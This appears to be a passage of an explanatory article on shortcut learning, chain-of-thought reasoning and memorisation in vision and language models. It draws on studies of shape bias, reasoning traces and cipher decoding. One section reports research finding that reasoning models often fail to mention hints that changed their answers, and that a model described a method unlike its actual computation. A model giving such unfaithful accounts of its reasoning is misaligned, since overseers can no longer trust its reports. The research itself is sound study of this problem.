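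The networks probably relied on texture because it was enough for the task they were trained on. A network restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the shape of most objects, still had the right ImageNet category among its top five guesses 70% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the category. On these images, the restricted network's score was 10%. A ResNet-50 trained on them had a shape bias of 81%, up from 22% with the ordinary photographs, so the same design could learn to use shape when texture didn't predict the category.

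Later studies question whether the shape bias measures a preference for shape. In the original images, the texture fills the background as well as the object, so it takes up more space than the shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the texture from the background raised the scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on restyled images did. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) adds that the icons were silhouettes, which may have encouraged people to answer by shape.

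The score is also a ratio, so a model that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same shape bias as one that identifies 80% and 20%, as Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. Many of the original images are also unclear to people. When 88 participants identified one cue at a time, their agreement (on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. On a new set of images that Kim and colleagues designed to show each cue clearly, agreement was 0.98 for shapes and 0.80 for textures.

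Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time instead of setting two against each other. Twenty people and a range of networks classified ordinary photographs, copies smoothed to reduce texture, and copies cut into a 6-by-6 grid with the pieces shuffled. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy on the smoothed copies but only 28% on the shuffled ones. The researchers conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, meaning the contours of an object's parts, rather than on texture.

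That conclusion is less certain than it looks, because the two treatments were not equally strong. By the study's own measures, smoothing left about half of the texture, while shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. The comparison with people is more informative, since people and networks saw the same shuffled pictures. People kept 76% of their accuracy and two networks with modern designs or training kept 62% and 65%, so newer methods closed most of the gap. The result also fits poorly with the simple account that people rely on shape and networks on texture, because shuffling preserves texture and people still kept more of their accuracy than the networks did.

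### Vision models since 2023

The networks in the 2018 experiments are now old, and many current systems are vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, gave the original conflict images to a range of these models, including GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. When the models chose from a list of categories, their shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%, above the older networks but below the 96% for people. Changing only the wording of the prompt moved one model's shape bias between 49% and 72%, with little effect on accuracy. Since the pictures stayed the same, the score depends partly on which cue the model reports, not only on which cues it can detect. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may score differently.

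Two papers from 2026 suggest that the training task still strongly affects whether a network relies on texture or shape. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, standard image networks mostly relied on texture when tested on a set of small images whose texture and shape conflicted. Adding guidance from language during training moved them towards shape. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* reports that models trained to generate images rely on shape much more than traditional convolutional networks do.

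Another test hides a large shape in the arrangement of a scene, so a model must notice the overall layout to find it. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) describes this as effortless for people. GPT-4o identified the shape in 15% of the images, Gemini 2.0 Flash in 21% and Llama 4 Scout in 12%, even though the prompt told them to look for one. A ResNet-50 trained on restyled images identified it in 14%. Networks trained this way have a high shape bias, so a model can pass the conflict test and still be bad at recognizing a shape formed by several separate objects.

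Results for degraded images are mixed. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes vision-language models as still sensitive to degraded images but notes that mild degradation sometimes raises their accuracy. Many benchmark questions get almost the same answer however degraded the image is, so an average score can hide the cases where degradation matters. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a study of 84 versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, in which the design of the image-processing part strongly affected sensitivity to blur.

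*DistortBench* (2026) tests whether people and models can identify which distortion a picture has, which is a different skill from recognising an object despite the distortion. The majority answer of a group of people was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 61.9% for the best of 18 models and 51.6% for GPT-5.4. The human figure comes from only 233 images and could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 72%, so the best model may be as accurate as people.

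### Do people and models fail on the same images?

Two systems can have the same accuracy but get different images wrong. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, compared the mistakes that people and 31 models made on pictures from the same 16 categories. The pictures had distortions such as noise, blur and low contrast, each at several strengths.

There is no obvious way to say how much blur is as bad as a given amount of noise, so the researchers ordered the distortions by how difficult people found them. They converted accuracy $a$ to its logit, $\ln(a/(1-a))$, which spreads out values near 100%. Each distortion at each strength then received the score

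$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_d - \bar{l}_{ud}}{s_{ud}}$$

where $\bar{l}_d$ and $\bar{l}_{ud}$ are people's average logits on distorted and undistorted images, and $s_{ud}$ is the standard deviation on undistorted images. The undistorted average was 2.14, or about 89% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.28. A distortion that reduced everyone's accuracy to 70% would therefore score about −4.6.

A clustering method divided the scores into four groups: little or no effect, mild, severe, and unrecognisable. People scored at chance on the unrecognisable images, so the researchers left those out when they ranked the models. They call the mild and severe groups "near-OOD" and "far-OOD", but the scale measures how hard the images are for people, not how far they are from a model's training data. A severely blurred image might be similar to the training data of a model trained on blurred pictures.

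To compare mistakes, they used two measures. Error consistency concerns whether two systems are right and wrong on the same images, beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance:

$$EC = \frac{p_{obs} - p_{exp}}{1 - p_{exp}}$$

Here $p_{obs}$ is the fraction of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and $p_{exp}$ is the fraction expected by chance. If a person and a model each get 80% right, chance gives $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$. If they match on 84% of images, error consistency is $0.16/0.32 = 0.5$. The other measure, misclassification agreement, covers only images that both get wrong and measures whether they choose the same wrong category. The researchers averaged the two measures and divided by the agreement between people, because people's disagreements with one another limit how closely a model can be expected to match them.

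Under mild distortion, the vision-language models and convolutional networks were closer to people than vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Under severe distortion, the vision-language models and vision transformers were about equally close to people, and much closer than convolutional networks, whose error consistency with people fell almost to zero under severe blur and noise. No model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other. Vision transformers were often more accurate than convolutional networks on clear pictures, so lower accuracy alone does not explain their weaker match with people under mild distortion.

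The vision-language models in this study were versions of CLIP and a similar model called BLIP, so the ranking may not apply to chatbots that accept pictures. We also cannot attribute the ranking to network design alone, because the convolutional networks had trained on ImageNet, while CLIP learned from a far larger set of captioned images. The study grouped EfficientNet with the vision transformers, although it is usually classed as a convolutional network. Only four people viewed each kind and strength of distortion, so the human baseline is rather noisy.

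### What reduces reliance on shortcuts?

Changing the training images has large measured effects, but it can reduce accuracy. The ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues trained only on restyled images handled almost every distortion better than the ordinary network, except blur. However, its accuracy on normal ImageNet photographs was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network. Training on restyled and normal images together, followed by more training on normal ones, raised accuracy to 76.7% and improved how well the network located objects.

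Lu and colleagues instead imitated the development of human sight. Their networks started with blurred, low-contrast and almost colourless images, which became gradually clearer during training. With ordinary training, a ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0%. One version of the new training gave 0.70 and 65.0%, and a stronger version gave a shape bias of 0.83 but lowered accuracy by 4.3 percentage points. The strongest version reached a shape bias of 0.90. Under severe noise, blur and bad weather, the networks were about twice as accurate as ordinary ones. Low contrast had the largest effect, giving a shape bias of 0.73 by itself, compared with 0.41 for blur. Presenting the same degraded images in random order worked less well, so variety alone does not explain the gain.

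Reweighting, the standard correction for covariate shift, can also weaken a shortcut. In the cow and camel example, the developer could give each mismatched image 19 times the weight of a matched one, so that the two groups count equally. The background rule would then score only 50% on the weighted training data, while the outline rule would still score 90%, so training would favour the outline. This requires some mismatched images and usually labels identifying them. A large network might also memorise those few images and keep using the background for the rest, much as the networks in Shah's experiment seem to have memorised exceptions. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) finds that simplicity bias can harm one group even when the data is balanced and there is no obvious shortcut, if that group's examples are more complex for the model.

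An invariance penalty, such as the one used in risk extrapolation (REx), discourages the network from doing better on one source of data than on another. Imagine that the background matches the animal in 99% of photographs from one website and 91% from another. A rule based on the background is wrong on 1% and 9% of them, while a rule based on the animal's outline is wrong on 10% from each site. If training minimises the average error plus the gap between the two errors, the background rule scores 5 + 8 = 13 and the outline rule scores 10 + 0 = 10, so training favours the outline rule. If the background matched in 95% of photographs from both websites, the background rule would score 5 + 0 = 5, and training would favour it instead.

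We cannot use these calculations to predict how large the gains would be in practice, because they compare two fixed rules, whereas a real network can mix cues or memorise examples. Methods that seem likely to help may also fail. Shah and colleagues tried combining several independently trained networks, and training on inputs deliberately altered to cause mistakes. With both methods, the networks still did not use the complex cues in the synthetic data.

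Developers also need to know which cue is the shortcut. Burgert and colleagues found that models for medical images depended more on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images more on texture. Diseased tissue may differ in colour from healthy tissue, so removing colour could take away the evidence that a doctor would use.

### Shortcuts in human learning

People use shortcuts too. A student might notice that the longest option on a multiple-choice test is often correct, and do well by choosing it until they take a test without that pattern. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) note that linguists, education researchers and psychologists who study animals know of related problems. They suggest that shortcut learning may be common to both biological and artificial learners.

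This is a good reply to anyone who takes shortcuts as proof that networks learn in a fundamentally different way from people, but it doesn't show that both are equally vulnerable to the same shortcuts. The student's trick works for much the same reason as the grass behind the cow, but a person who has learned what a cow is would rarely mistake one on a beach for a camel. For distorted pictures, the agreement measured in 2026 suggests that people share many of their mistakes with one another and fewer with models. A person checking a model's answers may therefore be poor at guessing which pictures it will get wrong.

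## Reasoning one step at a time

The image networks in the cow and camel example answer in a single pass. A language model can also write out its working step by step, which is the second meaning of "linear" reasoning. Transformers have to do this for long calculations because of their design. People who think aloud also mostly work step by step, so a fair comparison has to examine how people and models start on a problem, check their steps and abandon them.

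### A fixed number of layers for each token

To produce a token, a transformer passes signals through its layers once, in order. It uses the same number of layers to complete a familiar name as to answer a hard sum. As the text grows, attention compares the current token with more earlier ones, so the total work grows too. But the network makes these comparisons in parallel, so the number of steps that must happen one after another to produce a token stays the same.

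A network's fixed number of layers is a problem for tasks with many dependent steps. For example, the task might be to find a ball hidden under one of five cups, given a written list of shuffles that each rearrange the cups. One way is to follow the ball through one shuffle at a time. A quicker method merges neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then merges the results in pairs, and so on until one shuffle is left, which takes about 10 rounds for 1,000 shuffles. With either method, a longer list needs more rounds, but the number of layers stays the same.

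Writing gets around this limit. If the model writes down the ball's position after every shuffle, the next pass can start from that position at the first layer. A network with 50 layers that writes 1,000 tokens could carry out up to 50,000 layers of computation in sequence. The model can also reuse results it computed inside the network for earlier tokens, but only in a higher layer than the one that produced them. Any chain of operations longer than the number of layers must therefore go through the written text at some point.

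People can vary how long they think before each word. Someone doing mental arithmetic can stay silent for a minute before saying a number. But most people can hold only a few intermediate results in mind, so they use paper for long sums.

### Proofs about written steps

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) made the limit precise for transformers that answer immediately and whose internal numbers can have slightly more digits as the input gets longer. Any problem such a transformer can solve can also be solved by a circuit of reasonable size with a fixed number of layers, whose gates count how many of their inputs are on. Complexity theorists widely believe, but haven't proved, that such circuits can't follow the ball through arbitrarily long lists of shuffles.

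In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), the same two researchers asked how much intermediate text helps. The answer depends on how the number of intermediate tokens grows with the length $n$ of the input:

- If it grows only as fast as $\log n$, the transformer can solve slightly more problems than before at best.
- If it grows in proportion to $n$, the transformer can handle tasks like the cups, in which it has to keep track of which of a fixed set of situations it is in.
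- If it can grow as any fixed power of $n$, the transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Most practical algorithms fall in this class.

*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves similar results for school mathematics. A transformer with a fixed number of layers would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the problem to evaluate arithmetic expressions or solve systems of linear equations without writing out steps, again assuming a standard conjecture. If it writes out the steps, a transformer of fixed size can solve them. When Feng and colleagues trained transformers on such tasks, the ones that learned from worked solutions succeeded and the ones that had to give the answer directly failed.

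The positive results show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. The negative results concern problems that grow without limit, so they don't imply that a particular model will lose track of the ball after 20 shuffles. Together, the results still give good reason to think that a chain of thought can let a model compute things it otherwise couldn't, rather than merely displaying what it computes.

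### A small chance of error at every step

A longer chain of steps has more places to go wrong. If each of $n$ steps is right with probability $p$, and the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are right is $p^n$. With $p = 0.99$ and $n = 100$, this is 37%. If the model checks its work and repairs 90% of its errors, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance that all 100 steps are right rises to about 90%.

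| Assumption (average step accuracy 99% before checking) | All 100 steps right |
|---|---|
| Independent errors, no checking | 37% |
| Checking repairs 90% of errors | 90% |
| A second, independent check repairs 90% of the rest | 99% |
| No checking, but all errors fall on one problem in ten | 90% |

The last row shows how much the share of problems solved depends on whether errors are independent. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on nine problems out of ten and gets each step of the tenth wrong 10% of the time. Its average step accuracy is still 99%, but it solves 90% of the problems instead of 37%. Errors probably cluster like this in practice, since a model that misreads the question can follow the wrong reading through every later step.

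Clustering has the opposite effect on checking, making repeated checks less useful. The second check in the table helps only if it catches errors that the first one missed. If the misunderstanding that caused a kind of error also makes the model overlook it, the figure will stay at 90% however many times the model checks.

The formula also assumes that one wrong step ruins the answer. This is usually true in long division, but a person searching for a proof can try three approaches that fail and still find one that works.

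### What reasoning models changed

Reasoning models check and abandon steps far more than earlier language models did. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,260 traces, the written working of three reasoning models and two ordinary language models. The tasks were competition mathematics, advanced science questions and arguments about debatable statements. Language models split the traces into about 248,000 steps and labelled how each step related to earlier ones, for example whether it followed from, checked or contradicted them.

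On average, a trace contained 19.1 checks of intermediate steps and 6.1 checks of a final answer. When a model corrected an earlier step, the new version was more likely than the original to be right and to contribute to a correct final answer. Checks of a final answer seem less useful. According to earlier studies that Lee and colleagues cite, most end with the model restating the answer, whether it is right or wrong.

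They also found that most wrong steps in the reasoning models' traces did not feed into the final answer. Multiplying step accuracies would therefore greatly underestimate how often these models are right, at least on such tasks. Researchers have to measure accuracy on longer problems directly rather than calculate it from the accuracy of each step.

The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B come from different companies and started from different base models, but the patterns of steps in their traces were much more alike than those of two ordinary models from the same companies. This could be because the training methods were similar, or because one model was trained on text that another generated.

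These results depend on automatic labels. Four of the researchers labelled 31 traces by hand and agreed closely. The best language model matched their labels well for types of step (an F1 score of 0.87, where 1 is perfect) but less well for the links between steps (0.65). The counts are probably reliable for the large differences but less so for the details.

### Comparing people who think aloud with models that write

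*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison so far between people's reasoning and models' written reasoning. The current version covers about 192,000 traces from 18 models and 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud.

The researchers drew up a list of 28 "elements" of reasoning from cognitive science. They include sequential organisation (putting steps in order where order matters), forward chaining (working from known facts towards the goal), selective attention (picking out the relevant details) and self-awareness (judging what one knows and whether one can solve the problem). GPT-4.1, a language model, scored each element in each trace as absent (0), partly present (1) or present (2). Longer traces contain more elements, so the researchers adjusted the scores for length.

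People and models solved the same 30 problems, which were written for the study and required no special expertise. Ten were story problems involving a calculation, ten asked for a diagnosis and a remedy, and ten were "case analyses", which involve several stakeholders and no single right answer. The 240 people, recruited online, each solved about six problems, and the 15 text models each solved all 30.

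Every element that people used also appeared in the models' traces, and 25 of the 28 were more common in models after the length adjustment. Sequential organisation was 67% more common in models. Only two elements were more common in people, self-awareness (by 7.5%) and awareness of context, such as constraints and other people involved (by 21.6%).

These figures mix correct and incorrect attempts, and the mixture was very different for the two groups. People were right on 38% of their attempts. The paper's averages imply about 80% for the models. The comparison looks rather different for correct traces alone:

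| Element (average score, 0 to 2) | People, all | Models, all | People, correct | Models, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential organisation | 1.09 | 1.82 | 1.50 | 1.89 |
| Forward chaining | 1.11 | 1.69 | 1.64 | 1.80 |
| Verification (checking a step or conclusion) | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Self-awareness | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Awareness of context | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.49 |

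Among correct traces, the gap in sequential organisation shrinks from 67% to 26%, and models score slightly higher than people on self-awareness. People's correct answers may have come mostly from easier problems, which would skew this comparison too. But it suggests that much of the apparent difference in style is a difference between successful and unsuccessful attempts.

Step-by-step reasoning is also associated with correct answers in people. Of all 28 elements, forward chaining differed most between people's correct and incorrect traces, by 0.86 points, compared with 0.54 in models. Twelve elements were significantly more present in correct traces for both people and models.

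Speech and writing also record thought differently. Li and colleagues point out that people leave well-practised steps unsaid, which lowers their scores for most elements. Someone who says "so that's forty dollars" may have multiplied, added and subtracted in their head first. A model that wrote out the same calculation would receive credit for each step.

### Checking when there is no answer to recompute

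A larger difference appears when problems are less structured. From story problems to case analyses, the average verification score fell by 0.76 in models and 0.16 in people. Evaluation, which means judging whether the whole approach is working, fell by 0.72 in models and 0.08 in people. Self-awareness and attention to goals both fell in models but rose slightly in people.

Li and colleagues suggest that training causes this. Reasoning models train largely on tasks with checkable results, so they may learn to check steps they can recompute, as in arithmetic, but not steps where they have to judge whether an argument is good. This is plausible, but the study didn't vary the training to test it. Models also verified more than people overall, so their steeper fall started from a higher level. Their checking depends more on the type of problem than people's does, but they don't necessarily check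 less than people on every case analysis.

Forward chaining and sequential organisation also fell on case analyses, by similar amounts in people and models. This counts against the idea that models keep to a fixed sequence of steps where people would change their approach. People kept up their monitoring better than models did.

### Starting before understanding the problem

In the larger collection of traces, Li and colleagues found that forward chaining was the most common first element. It came first in 36% of traces on algorithmic problems, such as solving an equation, and in 45% on diagnosis problems. But when they built up the sequence most closely associated with correct answers, it began with selective attention. Similarly, research on human experts has found that physics experts first work out which principles a problem involves, while novices start from its surface features.

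The percentages also mean that more than half of the traces began with something other than forward chaining. This larger collection includes no human traces, so there is no human percentage for comparison. On the 30 problems given to both people and models, their successful sequences shared five of seven elements, and both began with forward chaining on story problems. Starting immediately seems fine when the method is obvious.

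A second study gives a more favourable picture of how models begin. In *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy*, Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos (2026) sorted the reasoning steps of seven open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) into six types of thinking that teachers use to classify exercises. On mathematics problems, recalling and understanding were most common at the start and fell sharply within the first fifth of a trace. Applying a procedure was the most common type in the middle, and in most models evaluation became more common towards the end.

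So models often do restate a problem before they calculate, but restating it is different from selecting what matters in it. A model that copies out every number in a story, including an irrelevant one, has only recalled the problem. Both studies may therefore be right, especially as they used different categories and largely different problems.

### Telling a model how to proceed

If successful traces tend to follow a certain order, an instruction to follow that order might help. Li and colleagues tested this with 15 open-weight models. For each type of problem, they used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to turn the sequence of elements most associated with success into written instructions, which they placed before the problem. Each model received 50 problems of each type, half of which it had previously solved.

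The five strongest models improved by 9.7 percentage points on ill-structured problems (case analyses, design tasks and dilemmas). Across all problems, they improved from 59.0% to 64.3%. The five weakest lost 3.6 points on average, and one very small model lost 13.1. The researchers suggest that following a plan in several phases is itself demanding, so weak models lose more from the disruption than they gain from the plan.

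The gain shows that the stronger models could do better than they did by default, but it is weaker evidence that they reasoned more like people. Most of the gain came from dilemmas, where scores rose by 18.8 points, compared with only 2.0 on design tasks. Because dilemmas have no agreed solution, GPT-4.1 judged each answer against a reference answer written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had also written the instructions. Part of the improvement could therefore mean only that the answers became more like Claude's. "Strongest" also means strongest of these five models, the largest of which has 70 billion weights and none of which is a leading commercial system.

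### How the first version differed

People still repeat some claims from the first version of *Cognitive Foundations*, released in November 2025. That version based its comparison of people and models on 30 hand-annotated traces. Self-awareness was strongly present in 49% of human traces and 19% of model traces, and abstraction in 54% and 36%. The paper described people as using nested structures and monitoring themselves, and models as relying on "shallow sequential chaining".

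The current version has far more human data and supports a much weaker contrast between people and models. The difference in self-awareness is now small. Models show more abstraction and hierarchical organisation than people, although the researchers changed how they measure presence, so the old and new numbers aren't directly comparable. The finding that holds up best is that models monitor themselves less as problems become less structured.

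In the first version, whether the person or the model used more tokens also depended on the example chosen. One problem asks whether dominoes can cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. They can't, because the missing squares have the same colour and every domino covers one square of each colour. A person explained this in 166 tokens. DeepSeek-R1 used 7,632, including some to list squares along the diagonal and give them the wrong colours. But on a task about healthcare reform, the person used 2,071 tokens and looked things up on the web, while the model used 747.

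### Planning, parallel paths and hidden steps

A language model writes one token at a time, but it doesn't always work out the words in that order. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced signals inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, as it completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Signals for the word "rabbit" were active before the model wrote the first word of the second line. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote a different line ending in another rhyme, "habit". When they inserted signals for "green" instead, it wrote a line that led up to "green". The model had evidently chosen the last word before writing the rest of the line.

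The researchers also found that the model took several steps within a single pass. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it activated a representation of Texas and then produced "Austin". When they replaced this representation with one of California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". To add 36 and 59, the model used one path to estimate the answer and another to work out the last digit, then combined the two.

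This is good evidence that planning and parallel computation can occur, because the researchers changed the internal signals and the output changed as predicted. It doesn't show how common they are. The researchers report that their methods gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Other researchers have let models reason without writing. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao and colleagues (2024) modified GPT-2, a small, old model, to feed its final layer's numbers back in as the next input instead of turning them into a token. A list of numbers can represent several options at once, whereas a token commits the model to one. On a logic task that required searching through a network of statements, this method reached 97% accuracy, against about 78% for an ordinary chain of thought. On school arithmetic problems,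 it did worse than the chain of thought, with 34% against 43%.

Geiping and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a model that can run the same block of layers repeatedly before it produces a token. The amount of computation per token is usually fixed, but in this model it can vary. The model still works in sequence, though a reader can't see the steps.

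Software around a model can also run several lines of reasoning in parallel. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues describe two early methods. One samples many chains of thought and keeps the most common answer, and the other explores a tree of partial solutions. If five independent chains each have a 60% chance of being right, at least three of them will be right 68% of the time. As with repeated checking, the benefit disappears if all the chains share a misunderstanding.

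### How far a written trace shows the computation

A chain of thought can contain real intermediate results without being a complete or accurate account of how a model reached its answer. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. That description didn't match the two paths they found inside the network.

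Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether models mention a hint they have used. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to a particular answer, and looked at cases in which the hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Both models are from early 2025. The questions also needed little serial computation, so a model could choose an answer without relying on its written reasoning. It is less free to do this when a calculation is too long for one pass, because some intermediate results have to go through the tokens it writes.

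The structure of written reasoning can mislead. Lee and colleagues compared how steps were connected in the text with measurements of which steps influenced later ones, and the two did not match. A step that begins with "therefore" may depend very little on the sentence before it.

The same problem affects the comparison with people. *Cognitive Foundations* measures what people say and what models write. A model that starts with forward chaining may already have identified the important features of the problem in its hidden layers, and a person who says nothing about checking may have checked silently. Psychologists who recorded people thinking aloud dealt with this difficulty by comparing what people said with an independent record of what they did.

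Researchers can test models more directly. They have cut chains of thought short to see whether the answer changes, but this treats the whole trace as one unit. Li and colleagues propose altering individual elements, for example changing a verification step's result from "correct" to "wrong". If the model still gives the same answer, that check probably had little to do with how it reached the answer.

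## Familiar and altered versions of the same problem

People who can do a sum about apples can usually do the same sum about pears. A language model's training data contains some problems, and some answers, far more often than others, so the model might do well on a familiar problem and badly on an altered version. Researchers test this with matched variants, which need the same method as the original. The best-known results come from models released in 2023 and 2024, and some of the differences in performance between original and altered problems have disappeared in newer models.

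### Why a common answer should be easier

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, argue that we can predict where a language model will fail from what developers trained it to do, which is mostly to continue text from the internet. Given some input, the model looks for the most probable output. Bayes' rule splits that probability into two factors:

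$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \, P(\text{output})$$

The first factor measures how well a candidate answer fits the question, and the second measures how common the answer is as text, regardless of the question. If only one answer fits, the first factor should be zero for all the others, however common they are. But neural networks rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, so they can rank a common wrong answer above a rare correct one.

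Under this argument, models should also do worse on rare tasks, because they have had less training on which answers fit. Rare inputs should matter less often, since networks can usually handle new examples of a task they have learned. Rare inputs should matter most when the answer can't be worked out from the question, as with a public figure's birthday.

### A cipher worked by hand

A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. To decode it, number the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25, subtract the shift, and add 26 if the result is negative. The 13-place version, called rot-13, is popular on internet forums for hiding spoilers. It is over 100 times more common online than rot-12, which moves letters 12 places. Here is the word "stay" in both:

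| Plain letter | In rot-13 | Working | In rot-12 | Working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S (18) | F | 5 − 13 + 26 = 18 | E | 4 − 12 + 26 = 18 |
| T (19) | G | 6 − 13 + 26 = 19 | F | 5 − 12 + 26 = 19 |
| A (0) | N | 13 − 13 = 0 | M | 12 − 12 = 0 |
| Y (24) | L | 11 − 13 + 26 = 24 | K | 10 − 12 + 26 = 24 |

Rare shift ciphers are no harder than common ones for anyone who follows the rule. But when McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-4 on all 25 shifts, it decoded at least half the messages for shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common online, and under 3% for every other shift. Its wrong answers were often famous quotations, such as "To be or not to be" for a message about a doctor of humanities.

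Even within rot-13, GPT-4's accuracy depended on how probable the answer was. It decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, and 13% when it was an unlikely one, such as a sentence with its words shuffled. In another test, the correct answer said that some people's names were "chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote "changed". The two words differ by one letter in rot-13. If, for example, the model's reading of that letter favoured "chanted" by 19 to 1, but "changed" was 100 times more probable in such a sentence, the combined odds would favour "changed" by about 5 to 1. If the model read the letter more reliably, at 999 to 1, the combined odds would favour "chanted" by about 10 to 1.

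The study covered 11 tasks and five models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% when it wasn't. When models counted the words in a list, accuracy often rose at multiples of 10, which are common numbers in text. As predicted, rare inputs made little difference on most tasks but a large difference on questions about people's birthdays. Models didn't always do worse on rare tasks. Claude 3 did well on several rare shift ciphers, which suggests that it had learned a more general method, though it still did best with the common shift of 13.

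These experiments mostly asked for an answer straight away, without a chain of thought. McCoy and colleagues say they are claiming only that some versions of these tasks are harder for models than others, not that models can't do them. In the first version of the paper, *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), they call it remarkable that a system trained to predict words can decode rot-13 at all.

### What changed with a reasoning model

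In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), the same researchers repeated some of the tests with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It scored about the same on common and rare versions of five tasks, including ciphers, sorting and forming acronyms. All the earlier models had shown a large gap between the two versions on at least some of these tasks.

A gap between the two versions of a task can't appear when a model gets nearly everything right, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. In one, o1-preview had to sort words that all began with "i", and it did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. In the other, the model decoded rot-13 and rot-12 equally well when the answer was a likely sentence, but did better on rot-13 when the answer was less likely.

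The probability of the answer still had a large effect. In the cipher task, accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. The model also wrote more hidden reasoning for unlikely answers. It was nearly as accurate at forming acronyms from second letters (99.9%) as from first letters (100%), but it used far more tokens for second letters.

This fits the Bayesian account. Writing out the steps makes the model's prediction of each letter more certain, so its preference for common text has less effect on the answer. The preference remains because the model also writes the steps by predicting text. The Decoder's *language models use a probabilistic version of genuine reasoning* describes a related study of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1, in which the probability of the answer, memorisation and the number of steps all affected accuracy when the models wrote out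 their working.

There is little evidence on later models. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports that GPT-4o got at most 36% of ordinary texts exactly right with a shift of 12 under any of three conditions. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) improved several models' decoding by giving them better instructions, and the gains were larger for uncommon shifts. The paper suggests that the instructions helped models handle the wrap from A back to Z. If so, part of the gap came from models not applying a rule they could follow when told. In April 2026, a blogger at Invent with Python found that GPT-5.2 could read a rot-13 message, but rot-13 is the common shift, so this result tells us little about rare ones. Nobody seems to have published a full comparison of common and rare shifts for the leading models of 2026.

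### Adding in base 9

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the conventions of tasks rather than how common they were. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM 2 on 11 tasks, each with a usual version and a "counterfactual" one. The counterfactual tasks included writing code for a version of Python that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0, and judging chess openings with knights and bishops swapped.

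In the arithmetic task, the models added two-digit numbers in bases 8, 9, 10, 11 and 16. Base 9 uses the digits 0 to 8, and "10" means nine. To add 27 and 62 in base 9, we first add 7 and 2, which makes nine, so we write 0 and carry 1. Then 2 + 6 + 1 is also nine, so the answer is 100. A model that adds in base 10 instead would answer 89, which isn't a valid base-9 number because it contains the digit 9.

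GPT-4 was almost perfect at arithmetic in base 10 and much worse in base 9. A low score could mean that the model didn't understand what base 9 was, so Wu and colleagues added a simpler check of whether it could count in the new base. GPT-4 mostly passed. As with the ciphers, it did better in the more familiar versions: bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, rather than bases 9 and 11, which almost nobody uses, even though 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Worked examples in the prompt reduced the gap between base 10 and the other bases but didn't eliminate it.

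The models usually did better than chance on the altered tasks, so they weren't only reciting memorised answers. The results fit a mixture of a general method and habits tied to the usual version. We should expect people to slow down in base 9, since they have memorised that 7 + 6 is 13 and would have to convert it to 14. This experiment compared models only with themselves. A fair comparison with people would give them the same sums and record their time as well as their errors.

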